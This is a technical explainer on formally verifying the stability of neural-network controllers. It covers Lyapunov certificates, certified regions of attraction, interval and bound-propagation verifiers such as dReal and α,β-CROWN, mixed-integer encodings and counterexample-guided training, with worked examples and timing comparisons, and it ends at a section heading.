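# Formal Verification of Neural-Network Controllers: Certified Regions of Attraction and the Cost of Longer Horizons

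## What does it mean to certify that a neural-network controller is stable?

A controller is the part of a machine that measures the machine's condition and sets its next input, such as the torque of a motor or the angle of a wheel. Engineers now often train neural networks for this job. These networks tend to do well in simulation, but formally verifying that one is stable requires a computer-produced proof that, from every starting condition in a stated region, the machine settles at its intended resting state and stays there.

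The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method of proof in 1892. Software that can apply it to neural networks is recent, but proving that a neural controller is stable is already a standard test for such software. The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest between verification programs, include the stability of a neural controller for a model of a small quadrotor drone.

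### The closed loop and its region of attraction

Control engineers call the machine without its controller the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment; for a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. Time advances in steps, and the plant follows a rule x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), where u_k is the input at step k. The controller is a function π that turns the state into an input, u_k = π(x_k). Putting one into the other leaves a single function:

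x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k)) = g(x_k).

This is the closed-loop system in the notation of *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It contains no randomness, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

An equilibrium is a state that g maps to itself. By convention it is the origin, so g(0) = 0. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the usual definitions. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough to the origin converges to it.

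Neither definition requires a controller to work beyond a tiny neighborhood of the equilibrium. A controller that catches a pendulum only when it starts almost exactly upright can satisfy both, but it would be useless. The region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the trajectory converges to the equilibrium, is more practical. There is rarely a formula for it, so researchers look for a certified region, a set that they can prove lies inside the region of attraction. Trajectories that start outside the certified region may still converge, but the proof doesn't cover them.

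### Why simulations do not settle the matter

Simulating from many starting states and checking which trajectories converge cannot certify a region of attraction. The region contains infinitely many states, so a finite sample leaves some untested. Each simulation also stops after a finite time, but convergence depends on how the trajectory behaves over unlimited time.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) covers a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway from images. The researchers simulated it from nine starting positions, and in every run the aircraft stayed on the runway and converged to a location near its centre. But they wrote that such simulations "do not evaluate all possible trajectories" and so give no guarantee.

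The gaps between sampled states can contain many failures. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) attempted to verify the best-performing version of a trained driving controller. After 1.9 hours, the verification had returned 11,059 regions containing counterexamples. Simulations from representative states in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default setting and 8,713 with hard braking. The property was collision avoidance rather than convergence, but sampling can miss violations of either.

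A finite number of simulations can support a guarantee under extra assumptions. *Dynamic System Stability Verification Using Numerical Simulator* (2023) gets a deterministic assurance this way, but it assumes the closed loop is exponentially stable and relies on exact norm bounds, both of which need separate justification. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) instead sample the states where a stability condition comes closest to failing and estimate the worst case using extreme value statistics. Their method handled a system with 500 state variables, far more than exact methods usually can, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. The result isn't a proof for every state. They call it a "conditional statistical certificate" because a finite run can't in general show that the samples covered the state space well enough.

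### Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov's idea was to avoid trajectories altogether. A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and one can conclude that it will stop without ever solving for its motion. A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. It is a continuous function of the state with three properties on some domain D around the equilibrium:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D;
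- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in D except 0.

The last line is the decrease condition. For a continuous-time system, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), it becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0. V doesn't have to be a physical energy, and in recent work it is often a neural network itself.

This condition replaces a claim about unlimited time with an inequality about one step. A verifier, a program that bounds the expression over whole boxes of states at once, must still check that the inequality holds at every state in D. Many authors require a slightly stronger version, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. As long as the trajectory stays where this holds, V shrinks at least as fast as (1 − κ)^k.

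The decrease condition leads to a certified region through the sublevel sets of V. For some ρ > 0, let Ω be the set of all states with V(x) ≤ ρ. Suppose that Ω is closed, bounded and inside D, and that g is continuous.

Then no trajectory that starts in Ω ever leaves it. If x is in Ω, the decrease condition applies, so V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ ρ, and g(x) is also in Ω. The same argument applies to every later step. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant.

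Every such trajectory also converges to the equilibrium. The argument is close to the one Bof and colleagues give. Along the trajectory, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. Suppose c were positive. The trajectory would then remain among the states with c ≤ V(x) ≤ ρ, a closed and bounded set that excludes the origin. On that set, the drop V(x) − V(g(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. Each step would lower V by at least γ, so after more than (ρ − c)/γ steps V would be below c, a contradiction. So c = 0, and because V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state converges to it. Ω therefore lies inside the region of attraction.

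### A worked example

Take a plant with one state variable,

x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + x_k³ + u_k.

With no input, the state moves away from zero because each step multiplies it by at least 1.5. The controller is a network with two neurons, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. For any x, one term is zero and the other equals −x, so u = −x and the closed loop is g(x) = 0.5x + x³.

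Try V(x) = x². Then

V(g(x)) − V(x) = x²[(0.5 + x²)² − 1],

which is negative exactly when 0 < x² < 0.5, that is, when 0 < |x| < √0.5 ≈ 0.707. Every interval |x| ≤ r with r below 0.707 is a sublevel set inside this domain, so every starting state with |x| < 0.707 converges to zero. Here the answer is also exact. At x = √0.5 the closed loop maps the state to itself, so a trajectory that starts there never moves. Beyond that point each step carries the state further out: from 0.72 the trajectory goes through 0.733, 0.761, 0.821, 0.964, 1.377 and 3.297, and the next value is above 37.

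Now suppose that someone runs the verifier only on |x| ≤ 0.6. The proof succeeds and certifies that interval, which is about 85% of the true region of attraction. A trajectory that starts at 0.65 also converges, but the proof doesn't cover it. The remaining 15% is uncertified because of the choice of domain, not because of any fault in the controller.

In the same example, random sampling can fail to expose a false claim. Suppose a tester claims that every starting state with |x| ≤ 0.71 converges, and checks this with 100 random states from that interval. The claim is false, but only about 0.4% of the states in the interval fail to converge, so all 100 runs converge about two times in three.

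### Why decrease on a box does not certify the box

In one dimension with V = x², a box centred on the origin is itself a sublevel set. With two or more state variables, boxes and sublevel sets have different shapes. A verifier normally works on boxes, but showing that V falls everywhere in a box does not certify the whole box.

Suppose a closed loop in the plane rotates every state in the square [−1, 1]² by 45 degrees about the origin and shrinks its distance from the origin by 5% at each step. If V(x) is the squared distance from the origin, V falls by almost 10% per step throughout the square. But the corner (1, 1) moves to about (0, 1.34), which is outside the square, where the proof doesn't apply. If the dynamics there push states outward, the trajectory never comes back. The sublevel-set argument certifies only the disc of radius 1, the largest one that fits in the square. Yang, Dai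 and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that states in the box but outside the certified set have no guarantee of stability or convergence.

In continuous time, a trajectory must cross the boundary of a set to leave it, but in discrete time it can jump over the boundary and land far away, where V happens to be small. The invariance proof rules this out only if Ω contains every state with V(x) ≤ ρ, including any outside the box. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) handles this by drawing a second, larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the first, then choosing ρ below the smallest value of V in the gap between the two boxes. A trajectory that starts in Ω cannot land in the gap, because V would have to increase.

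Yang and colleagues instead have the verifier check directly that every state in the part of the sublevel set inside the box has its successor inside the box. That part is then the certified region, even where the box cuts the sublevel set off. In their example, the closed loop is g(x) = 0.9x on the same square, again with squared distance as V. The largest sublevel set that fits is a disc of area 3.14, but their test certifies the whole square, an area of 4, because every state in the square stays there. The gain is small for the rotating system because the radius can grow only from 1 to about 1.05 before some successor falls outside.

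In practice the loss can be much larger than in these toy cases. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified the decrease condition for an inverted pendulum on a square of area 576. The best of the six types of Lyapunov function they compared certified an area of 132 on average, about 23% of the square, and a plain quadratic function certified 60. On a vehicle path-tracking problem, the best type certified 13.6 out of 36. The size of a verified box is therefore a poor guide to the size of the certified region, and when a paper reports only the box, readers should not count its full volume as certified.

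### Three meanings of "horizon"

The literature uses the word "horizon" for three different counts of steps, and mixing them up makes results about computing time hard to read.

The certificate horizon, M, is the number of future steps that appear in the decrease condition. Everything above uses M = 1. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) also uses larger M, requiring V to decrease on a weighted average over M steps instead of at every step.

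The reachability horizon is the number of steps over which a program computes reachable sets, the sets of states that the system can occupy after one step, two steps and so on. In the scalar example, the starting interval |x| ≤ 0.6 shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.516 after one step and |x| ≤ 0.396 after two. For neural networks, exact sets are usually infeasible to compute, so the program computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one.

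The planning horizon is part of the controller. In model predictive control, the controller solves an optimisation problem over the next several inputs, applies one or a few of them, and solves again. *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard, 2022) distinguishes the planning horizon, N_p, from the number of steps in the decrease condition, m, which is no larger than N_p. Long and colleagues are less consistent. They call M the "certification horizon" but elsewhere describe V as declining "over the planning horizon", where they seem to mean the same steps.

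Verification time depends on the certificate horizon and the reachability horizon. Each additional step adds another copy of g, with the whole controller network inside it, to the calculation that the verifier must bound. Even in the scalar example, where g(x) is a polynomial of degree 3, two steps give degree 9 and three give degree 27. A longer planning horizon adds computing time mainly while the machine is running, and a network that maps the state directly to an input has no planning horizon.

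## How can a computer prove the decrease condition at every state?

Subtracting the two sides of the decrease condition turns it into a question about one function. Let

F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)),

the amount by which V falls in one step. The condition holds on a region exactly when F is positive at every state there except the equilibrium. A verifier therefore has to prove that a single function stays positive over infinitely many points. Researchers mainly use three kinds of software for this: satisfiability solvers, mixed-integer optimisers and bound propagation tools. They differ in which functions they accept, what they can conclude and how long they take.

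### Joining the controller, the plant and V

Verifiers usually take F as a computation graph, a list of elementary operations with arrows showing which result feeds into which. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks, Li and colleagues use ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 as a small example: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, add 3. For the scalar system of the previous section, with V(x) = x², the graph computes

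F(x) = x² − (1.5x + x³ + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x))².

The state x takes two routes through this graph. One goes straight into V, and the other passes through the controller and the plant before reaching a second copy of V. The routes meet only at the final subtraction. This layout causes much of the difficulty of verification, because bounding each route separately discards the information that both start from the same x.

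Because the verifier accepts only boxes, the user also has to exclude the states outside the sublevel set. Li and colleagues do this by having the verifier prove that, at every state x in a box B, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V falls by the required fraction κ and g(x) lies in B. In the scalar example with B = [−0.8, 0.8] and ρ = 0.36, states with |x| ≥ 0.6 satisfy V(x) ≥ ρ and need no further check. Requiring V to decrease on all of B would fail because V rises once |x| passes 0.707, even though the interval |x| < 0.6 has a valid certificate.

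### Interval bounds and the nine boxes

The simplest way to bound F over a box is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the graph. In the scalar example, the closed loop is g(x) = 0.5x + x³. On [0.2, 0.6], the first term of F, x², is at least 0.04, and the term subtracted from it, (0.5x + x³)², is largest at x = 0.6, where it is about 0.266. So F is at least 0.04 − 0.266, or about −0.226.

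A negative lower bound on F over a box is inconclusive, because F may still be positive everywhere in the box. The computer then cuts the box in half, bounds F on each half separately, and repeats the process wherever the bound is still negative.

| Box | Lower bound on F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.6] | 0.0400 − 0.2663 = −0.2263 | split |
| [0.2, 0.4] | 0.0400 − 0.0697 = −0.0297 | split |
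| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.1600 − 0.2663 = −0.1063 | split |
| [0.2, 0.3] | 0.0400 − 0.0313 = 0.0087 | proved |
| [0.3, 0.4] | 0.0900 − 0.0697 = 0.0203 | proved |
| [0.4, 0.5] | 0.1600 − 0.1406 = 0.0194 | proved |
| [0.5, 0.6] | 0.2500 − 0.2663 = −0.0163 | split |
| [0.5, 0.55] | 0.2500 − 0.1948 = 0.0552 | proved |
| [0.55, 0.6] | 0.3025 − 0.2663 = 0.0362 | proved |

The computer checks nine boxes in total and proves the decrease condition on five, which together cover [0.2, 0.6]: [0.2, 0.3], [0.3, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5], [0.5, 0.55] and [0.55, 0.6]. Because F(−x) = F(x), the condition also holds on their mirror images, which cover [−0.6, −0.2]. This procedure is called branch and bound.

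The first bound was poor because it used x = 0.2 in one term and x = 0.6 in the other. The true minimum of F on the interval is about 0.028, at x = 0.2. In a narrower box, the two values of x are closer together, so the error is smaller.

However, halving never proves the condition on a box that contains the equilibrium. On a box [0, u], the interval bound is 0 − (0.5u + u³)², which is negative for every u > 0. Many verification runs therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

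A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false inequality. It is complete if it always ends with a proof when the inequality is true and a counterexample when it is false. Interval bounds with halving are sound. They eventually yield a proof whenever F has a positive minimum on a closed box, but they can run forever if that minimum is exactly zero.

### Satisfiability solvers: dReal

dReal is a solver for formulas about real numbers, and for years it was the usual tool for verifying neural Lyapunov functions in continuous time. Users give it the negation of what they want to prove: does the region contain a state with F(x) ≤ 0? If the answer is no, the decrease condition holds throughout the region.

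Its main numerical technique is interval constraint propagation. Like the nine-box procedure, it computes a range for each expression over a box, but it also uses the constraint to remove states that cannot satisfy it. In the scalar example, a counterexample in [0.2, 0.6] would have to satisfy x² ≤ (0.5x + x³)². The right-hand side is at most 0.516², so x can be at most 0.516. Repeating this step on [0.2, 0.516] gives x ≤ 0.396, and further repeats give 0.260 and then 0.148 (all rounded up). The last bound is below 0.2, so the solver has shown that the box contains no counterexample without having to split it. In harder problems, the box can stop shrinking before the solver reaches an answer, and the solver then splits it and continues on each part.

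Numerical methods cannot in general distinguish a quantity that is exactly zero from one extremely close to it. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) addresses this by having the user choose a small positive tolerance δ. The solver then reports either that the formula is unsatisfiable or that a version of it loosened by δ is satisfiable.

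An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the decrease condition, but the other answer means only that some state satisfies F(x) ≤ δ, which may not be a real violation. On [0.2, 0.6], F never drops below 0.028, so with δ = 0.001 even the loosened formula has no solution and the solver must return "unsatisfiable". Raising δ to 0.05 makes the loosened formula true at x = 0.2, so the solver may return either answer, and a user could mistake a valid Lyapunov function for a failed one.

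dReal is thus sound when it reports a proof, and complete only up to δ. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), a δ-complete algorithm always terminates, and dReal also produces logical proofs of its answers that an interactive theorem prover can check. A user then doesn't have to trust the solver's own code.

The method accepts a very wide range of functions, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. It terminates, but it may take a long time. Gao and colleagues proved that the bounded problem is in NP when the functions are easy to compute, and the known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

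Checking a given V is also easier than finding one. To find V, a solver must choose parameters that make the condition hold at every state, so the formula it solves has a "there exists" before a "for all". *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the δ-complete approach to such formulas by combining interval constraint propagation with numerical optimisation and a counterexample-guided search.

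### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program optimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues used such programs in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) to verify the decrease condition for general discrete-time plants. Ledesma Martin and Pauli extended the method to other forms of V. The program maximises V(x_{k+1}) − V(x_k) over a box of states. If the maximum is negative, V decreases at the next step from every state in the box.

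The whole-number variables are there to represent the ReLUs. Let ẑ be a neuron's input and z its output, and suppose that ẑ lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, so that the neuron could be either on or off. The encoding adds a variable s and a binary variable a, which is 0 or 1:

- ẑ = z − s
- 0 ≤ z ≤ U·a
- 0 ≤ s ≤ −L·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last line forces s to zero, so z = ẑ and the input cannot be negative. If a = 0, the middle line forces z to zero, so ẑ = −s and the input cannot be positive. These two cases reproduce ReLU exactly. A neuron whose input cannot change sign in the box needs no binary variable, because its output is either ẑ or zero throughout the box.

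With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, although a good optimiser discards most without trying them. V appears twice in the problem, at x_k and x_{k+1}, so its undecided neurons can count twice. Smaller boxes help because they leave fewer neurons undecided.

L and U must be valid bounds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compute them layer by layer with interval arithmetic. If a layer's inputs have centre c and radius r, its outputs before the ReLU have centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where W and b are the layer's weights and biases and |W| takes the absolute value of each weight. Wu and colleagues explain why using a huge fixed number instead is unsafe. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by any constant above 1 gives another Lyapunov function, so no fixed number is large enough for every V. If U is too small, the program excludes real states without warning, and its proof may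 be false.

A plant containing sines or cubes does not fit into linear constraints. Both papers therefore divide the region into cells and enclose the plant in each cell between two affine functions, meaning a linear function plus a constant. In the scalar example on [0.2, 0.6], the cube satisfies

0.48x − 0.128 ≤ x³ ≤ 0.52x − 0.096.

The lower line touches the curve at x = 0.4, and the upper line joins the curve's two endpoints. The controller gives u = −x here, so the next state y satisfies 0.98x − 0.128 ≤ y ≤ 1.02x − 0.096. The optimiser then maximises y² − x² under these constraints. The maximum is negative, about −0.028 at x = 0.2, so one cell is enough where interval arithmetic needed nine boxes. The optimiser keeps x and y linked, so it cannot combine a small x with a large y.

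For plants without a convenient shape, Wu and colleagues give a cruder bound that needs only a Lipschitz constant λ, which limits how fast the plant's output can change. Within a cell, each component of the output differs from its value at the lower corner by at most λ times the total distance moved along the axes from that corner.

A negative maximum proves the decrease condition, because the affine bounds allow every next state that the real plant can produce. A positive maximum may come from a next state that the bounds allow but the plant never produces, so the method is incomplete with a fixed set of cells. Wu and colleagues check each apparent counterexample against the true dynamics and split the cell only if the counterexample is spurious. If the plant is itself a ReLU network, as in earlier work by Dai and colleagues, and V is also piecewise linear, every constraint is exact and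 the method is complete.

The controller and V must be piecewise linear, except that V may include quadratic terms. Those terms turn the program into a mixed-integer quadratic program, usually a non-convex one, which is generally slower to solve. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report times consistent with this for a procedure that verifies successive rings of states around the pendulum's training region without changing the networks. The runs took 88 to 115 seconds on average for the three types of V that kept the program linear and 120 to 137 seconds for the three with quadratic terms, all on an AMD Ryzen 7 5800X processor with 14 parallel workers. The comparison is rough because the runs did not all verify the same number of rings.

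### Linear bound propagation: α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN also replaces curved functions by straight lines, but it does so for every operation in the graph, including the ReLUs, and it uses no whole-number variables. What comes out is a single linear function of the state that lies below F throughout the box. Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box is trivial.

For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the two lines are

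αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ends of the graph at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. If the input cannot change sign, the ReLU is already linear on the box and no approximation is necessary.

Other operations have their own linear bounds. Where a sine curve bends downwards, the chord between its endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it; where it bends upwards, the chord lies above and any tangent lies below. For a product xy with x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the lower bound xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y, and similar products give the other bounds. The tool has such rules for many operations, including arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, tanh, sigmoid, maxima and matrix multiplication. It can therefore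 handle many smooth networks that a mixed-integer program cannot encode exactly.

#### The backward pass

The program combines these lines by working backwards from the output. It starts with the output, which has coefficient 1, and replaces it with a linear expression in the results that feed into it. It then replaces those results in the same way until only the state x is left. To get a lower bound, it uses the lower line for any result with a positive coefficient and the upper line for any result with a negative one. If a result feeds into several later operations, the program adds up its coefficients from all of them before replacing it.

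The scalar controller shows how this works on a box where both neurons are undecided. Take x in [−0.2, 0.6] and look for a lower bound on

1.5x + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

the part of the next state that remains without the cube. ReLU(−x) has coefficient +1, so it takes its lower line, −αx. ReLU(x) has coefficient −1, so it takes its upper line, 0.75x + 0.15. Adding everything up gives

1.5x − αx − 0.75x − 0.15 = (0.75 − α)x − 0.15.

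With α = 0, the smallest value of this line on the box is −0.3. The expression equals 0.5x, so its true minimum is −0.1. Interval arithmetic gives −0.9 because it adds the minimum of 1.5x, at one end of the box, to the minimum of the controller's output, at the other end. The backward pass gives a tighter bound because it partly cancels the coefficients of x before taking the minimum.

Each set of lines depends on the range of the operation's input. The program can find that range by running the same backward pass on the part of the graph that leads up to the operation. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to Li and colleagues.

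#### What α and β optimise

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter. In the example above, α = 0 and α = 1 both give −0.3, while α = 0.75 removes the x term and gives −0.15. The program searches for good values by gradient ascent, adjusting all the slopes in the network together to raise the final lower bound. Stopping the search early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

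The same freedom can settle the nine-box problem in one step. On [0.2, 0.6], any tangent to x² lies below it, and the chord of (0.5x + x³)² lies above that curve. Subtracting the chord from the tangent at the midpoint, x = 0.4, gives a lower bound on F of −0.012, just short of a proof. Moving the tangent point to x = 0.33 raises it to 0.011, and the whole interval is proved. (This treats (0.5x + x³)² as one operation; a real graph has several, each with its own error.)

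β comes in when the program splits a neuron instead of a box. Splitting ReLU(x) at zero produces two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and ReLU is exactly linear in each. The program has to make use of the extra condition without giving up its cheap backward pass. Where x ≥ 0, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower an expression, so a lower bound on the reduced expression is also valid for the original. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a price attached to the condition, and the program adjusts it along with α.

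In the case x ≥ 0 of the same example, ReLU(x) = x, so with α = 0 the backward pass gives the line 0.5x. Its minimum over the original box is −0.1, at x = −0.2, which the condition x ≥ 0 excludes. Setting β = 0.5 cancels the x term and raises the bound to 0, the true minimum for this case. In the case x ≤ 0, the best choices are α = 1 and β = 0, which give a bound of −0.1. The lower of the two bounds is therefore −0.1, which equals the true minimum over the box, whereas the best bound without a split was −0.15.

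#### The splitting loop

For control problems with few state variables, Li and colleagues mostly split the box of states itself, as in the nine-box example. The full procedure goes as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting states. If one turns up, stop and report it.
2. Run one backward pass over the whole box. If the lower bound is positive, stop and report a proof.
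3. Otherwise split the box, bound the parts and discard those with positive bounds. Split the rest again, looking for counterexamples along the way.
4. Report a proof when no boxes remain, or "unknown" when the time limit expires.

To choose which side of a box to cut, the tutorial prefers to multiply the width of each side by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear lower bound, and cut the side with the largest product. Cutting the longest side is simple but often wasteful. Suppose a box is 4 wide in position and 0.5 wide in velocity, with coefficients of 0.1 and 5. The products are 0.4 and 2.5, so the rule cuts the velocity side, even though the position side is eight times as long.

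A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once because each goes through the same arithmetic. Much of the tool's speed comes from this parallelism.

α,β-CROWN's bounds are sound at every stage, whatever the values of α and β. A single backward pass is incomplete, because its lines may be too loose. Splitting removes that limitation in principle whenever the inequality holds with some room to spare, and for ReLU networks splitting the neurons can do the same. In practice the time limit decides, and "unknown" says nothing about whether the controller is stable.

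The decrease condition is harder to bound for continuous-time systems because it contains the gradient of V. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool to these systems by adding the gradient calculation to the graph, with new bounding lines for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid.

They also removed a slow outer loop. Users often don't know in advance for which values of V the condition holds, and used to find the limits by bisection, with a complete verification run for each guess. The new version changes the limits during a single run. When it finds a counterexample near a limit, it moves that limit to exclude the counterexample. The boxes it has already proved remain proved, because the region only shrinks.

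### How fast are they?

The same 2025 paper by Li and colleagues reports that α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. The ratios below are calculated from the paper's reported times. All but the last system have two state variables. "Large" and "small" refer to the limit on the control input.

| System | dReal (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265.21 | 3.94 | 9,966 |
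| Double integrator | 359.27 | 3.00 | 120 |
| Pendulum, large | 1,479.55 | 3.64 | 406 |
| Pendulum, small | 1,709.19 | 3.94 | 434 |
| Path tracking, large | 113.72 | 3.77 | 30 |
| Path tracking, small | 142.20 | 3.67 | 39 |
| Cart with a pole (four variables) | no result | 76,443 | – |

The lower end of the range should be 30 instead of 40, and the upper end comes from a single system, the Van der Pol oscillator. Without it, the largest gain is 434-fold. α,β-CROWN takes nearly the same time on each of the two-variable systems, three or four seconds, while dReal's times differ by a factor of 345. Fixed overhead, such as starting the program, may make up much of α,β-CROWN's time, in which case the ratio mostly measures how difficult each problem is for dReal. The paper doesn't name the hardware used for either program, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the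 algorithm and how much, if any, comes from a faster machine.

In a later comparison, Liu (2026) specifies the hardware and reports smaller gains. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* describes the verification of neural Lyapunov functions for two continuous-time systems, again with two state variables each. dReal ran as 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN's bound propagation ran on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. On a model of two connected electrical generators, dReal took 1,044.80 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 20.32, a ratio of 51. On an artificial system with cubic terms, the times were 346.19 and 53.42 seconds, a ratio of 6.5. An H100 differs greatly from a set of processor cores, so these ratios reflect the hardware as well as the software. Still, they suggest that gains in the thousands are unusual, at least when dReal can use many cores.

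Wu and colleagues compared dReal with mixed-integer programming by using each as the verifier in their training procedure, which alternates between adjusting the networks and trying to verify them. On the inverted pendulum, dReal was slightly faster, averaging 6.0 seconds against 8.1. On path tracking, when the starting controller was a standard linear design, dReal took 421 seconds against 9.8 for mixed-integer programming and succeeded in only 60% of runs. When the starting controller came from reinforcement learning, every dReal run reached 600 seconds without a certificate, while mixed-integer programming always succeeded and averaged 14 seconds. These runs used an AMD Ryzen 9 5900X processor.

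The gap persisted on two larger problems, both run on an Intel Xeon Gold 6150. For the cart with a pole, the mixed-integer version took 0.9 hours on average, while dReal had not finished after two hours. For a six-variable model of a drone that takes off vertically, the mixed-integer version took 13 hours and dReal took more than 24. All of these times include training, which can take longer when the verifier returns less useful counterexamples, so they overstate or understate the difference between the solvers by an unknown amount.

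None of these three papers compares the speed of mixed-integer programming and α,β-CROWN on the same networks. The two methods can also be combined. Wu and colleagues, like Ledesma Martin and Pauli, use α,β-CROWN to compute affine bounds on the plant, then pass those bounds to CPLEX, a commercial optimiser that handles the ReLUs exactly.

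## How are controllers trained so that a large region can be certified?

A verifier can certify a large region only if the controller and V allow one, so researchers usually train the two together. The discrete-time methods below use the one-step decrease condition, M = 1, and the continuous-time methods require V to decrease at every instant. The methods differ mainly in which states they train on and where they require V to decrease.

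The certified volume also depends on factors other than training, such as the strength of the motor and the size of the box. Suppose the motor limits the input in the scalar example to |u| ≤ 0.5. To bring a positive state closer to zero, the input has to cancel more than 0.5x + x³. Beyond x ≈ 0.590 that takes an input larger than 0.5, so the state moves away whatever the controller does. Raising the limit to 1 moves this threshold to about 0.835. The size of the box matters because the certified region has to lie inside it. Two papers can therefore report very different volumes even if their training methods are equally good.

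### Training on counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, built a training loop for continuous-time systems out of two programs, a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts V and the controller by gradient descent on a finite set of sampled states. Its loss, the Lyapunov risk, is the average over the samples of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x))),

plus V(0)². It is zero when V(0) = 0 and V is neither negative nor rising at any sample. The falsifier is dReal, which searches the whole domain, apart from a small ball around the equilibrium, for a state that violates the conditions. Any state it finds joins the samples, and the learner runs again. The loop ends when dReal proves that no violation is left. Because of dReal's tolerance, some of the states it returns are not real violations, but an unnecessary training sample does no harm.

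The scalar example can illustrate one round of a similar loop. Suppose the controller is u = −cx with c = 1, V(x) is still x², and the box is |x| ≤ 0.8. V rises at x = 0.8, so that state is a counterexample. One gradient step on V(g(x)) − V(x) at this state, with a learning rate of 0.2, raises c to about 1.29. V now falls everywhere in the box except at the equilibrium, and the true region of attraction has grown from |x| < 0.707 to |x| < 0.890. With thousands of weights instead of one, a step that makes V fall at one state can make it rise at another, so the loop usually needs many rounds.

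Training also needs a reasonable starting point. Chang and colleagues start from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard controller for a plant approximated by a linear system near its equilibrium. They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. However, the certificate doesn't hold for at least one of their four examples, a vehicle following a circular path. Li and colleagues found that the published code forces the steering input to zero at the target state. A vehicle can't follow a circle without steering, so the target isn't an equilibrium.

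Calling a solver in every round is slow, and both methods that Dai and colleagues tried in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) still depend on one. The first runs the loop with a mixed-integer solver in place of dReal. The second keeps no list of counterexamples. The solver finds the worst violation in the domain, and gradient descent on the weights reduces it directly.

Wu and colleagues searched for violations mostly with gradients. Their program starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and clips it to the box. It trains on the violations it finds and a sample of older ones, and calls the mixed-integer solver only after a fixed number of training steps. When they used the solver to find every counterexample instead, the average certified area for the pendulum fell from 61 to 42, and the running time rose from 8 seconds to more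 than 300. On path tracking, the success rate fell from 100% to 10%.

Their comparison with older methods is less clear-cut. With the pendulum's torque limited to 6 newton-metres, their method certified an area of 61 ± 31 (mean and standard deviation) and always succeeded, while the method of Chang and colleagues averaged 13 ± 27 and succeeded in 20% of runs. But failed runs count as zero, so an average of 13 means about 65 per successful run. The new method was much more reliable, but it didn't certify larger regions when both methods worked. The domains also differ, with a disc of radius 6 for the older method and a square of side 24 for the new one. In the same table, the older method without a torque limit certified 11 ± 4.6 and succeeded in every run.

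Wu and colleagues reported a certificate for the six-variable vertical take-off drone, the system behind the 13-hour runs in the previous section, but this result doesn't stand. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state with at least one coordinate smaller than 0.1, when it should have left out only a small cube around the equilibrium. The states left out make up 47% of the six-dimensional box. With the error corrected, training no longer succeeded.

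### Requiring decrease only inside the region

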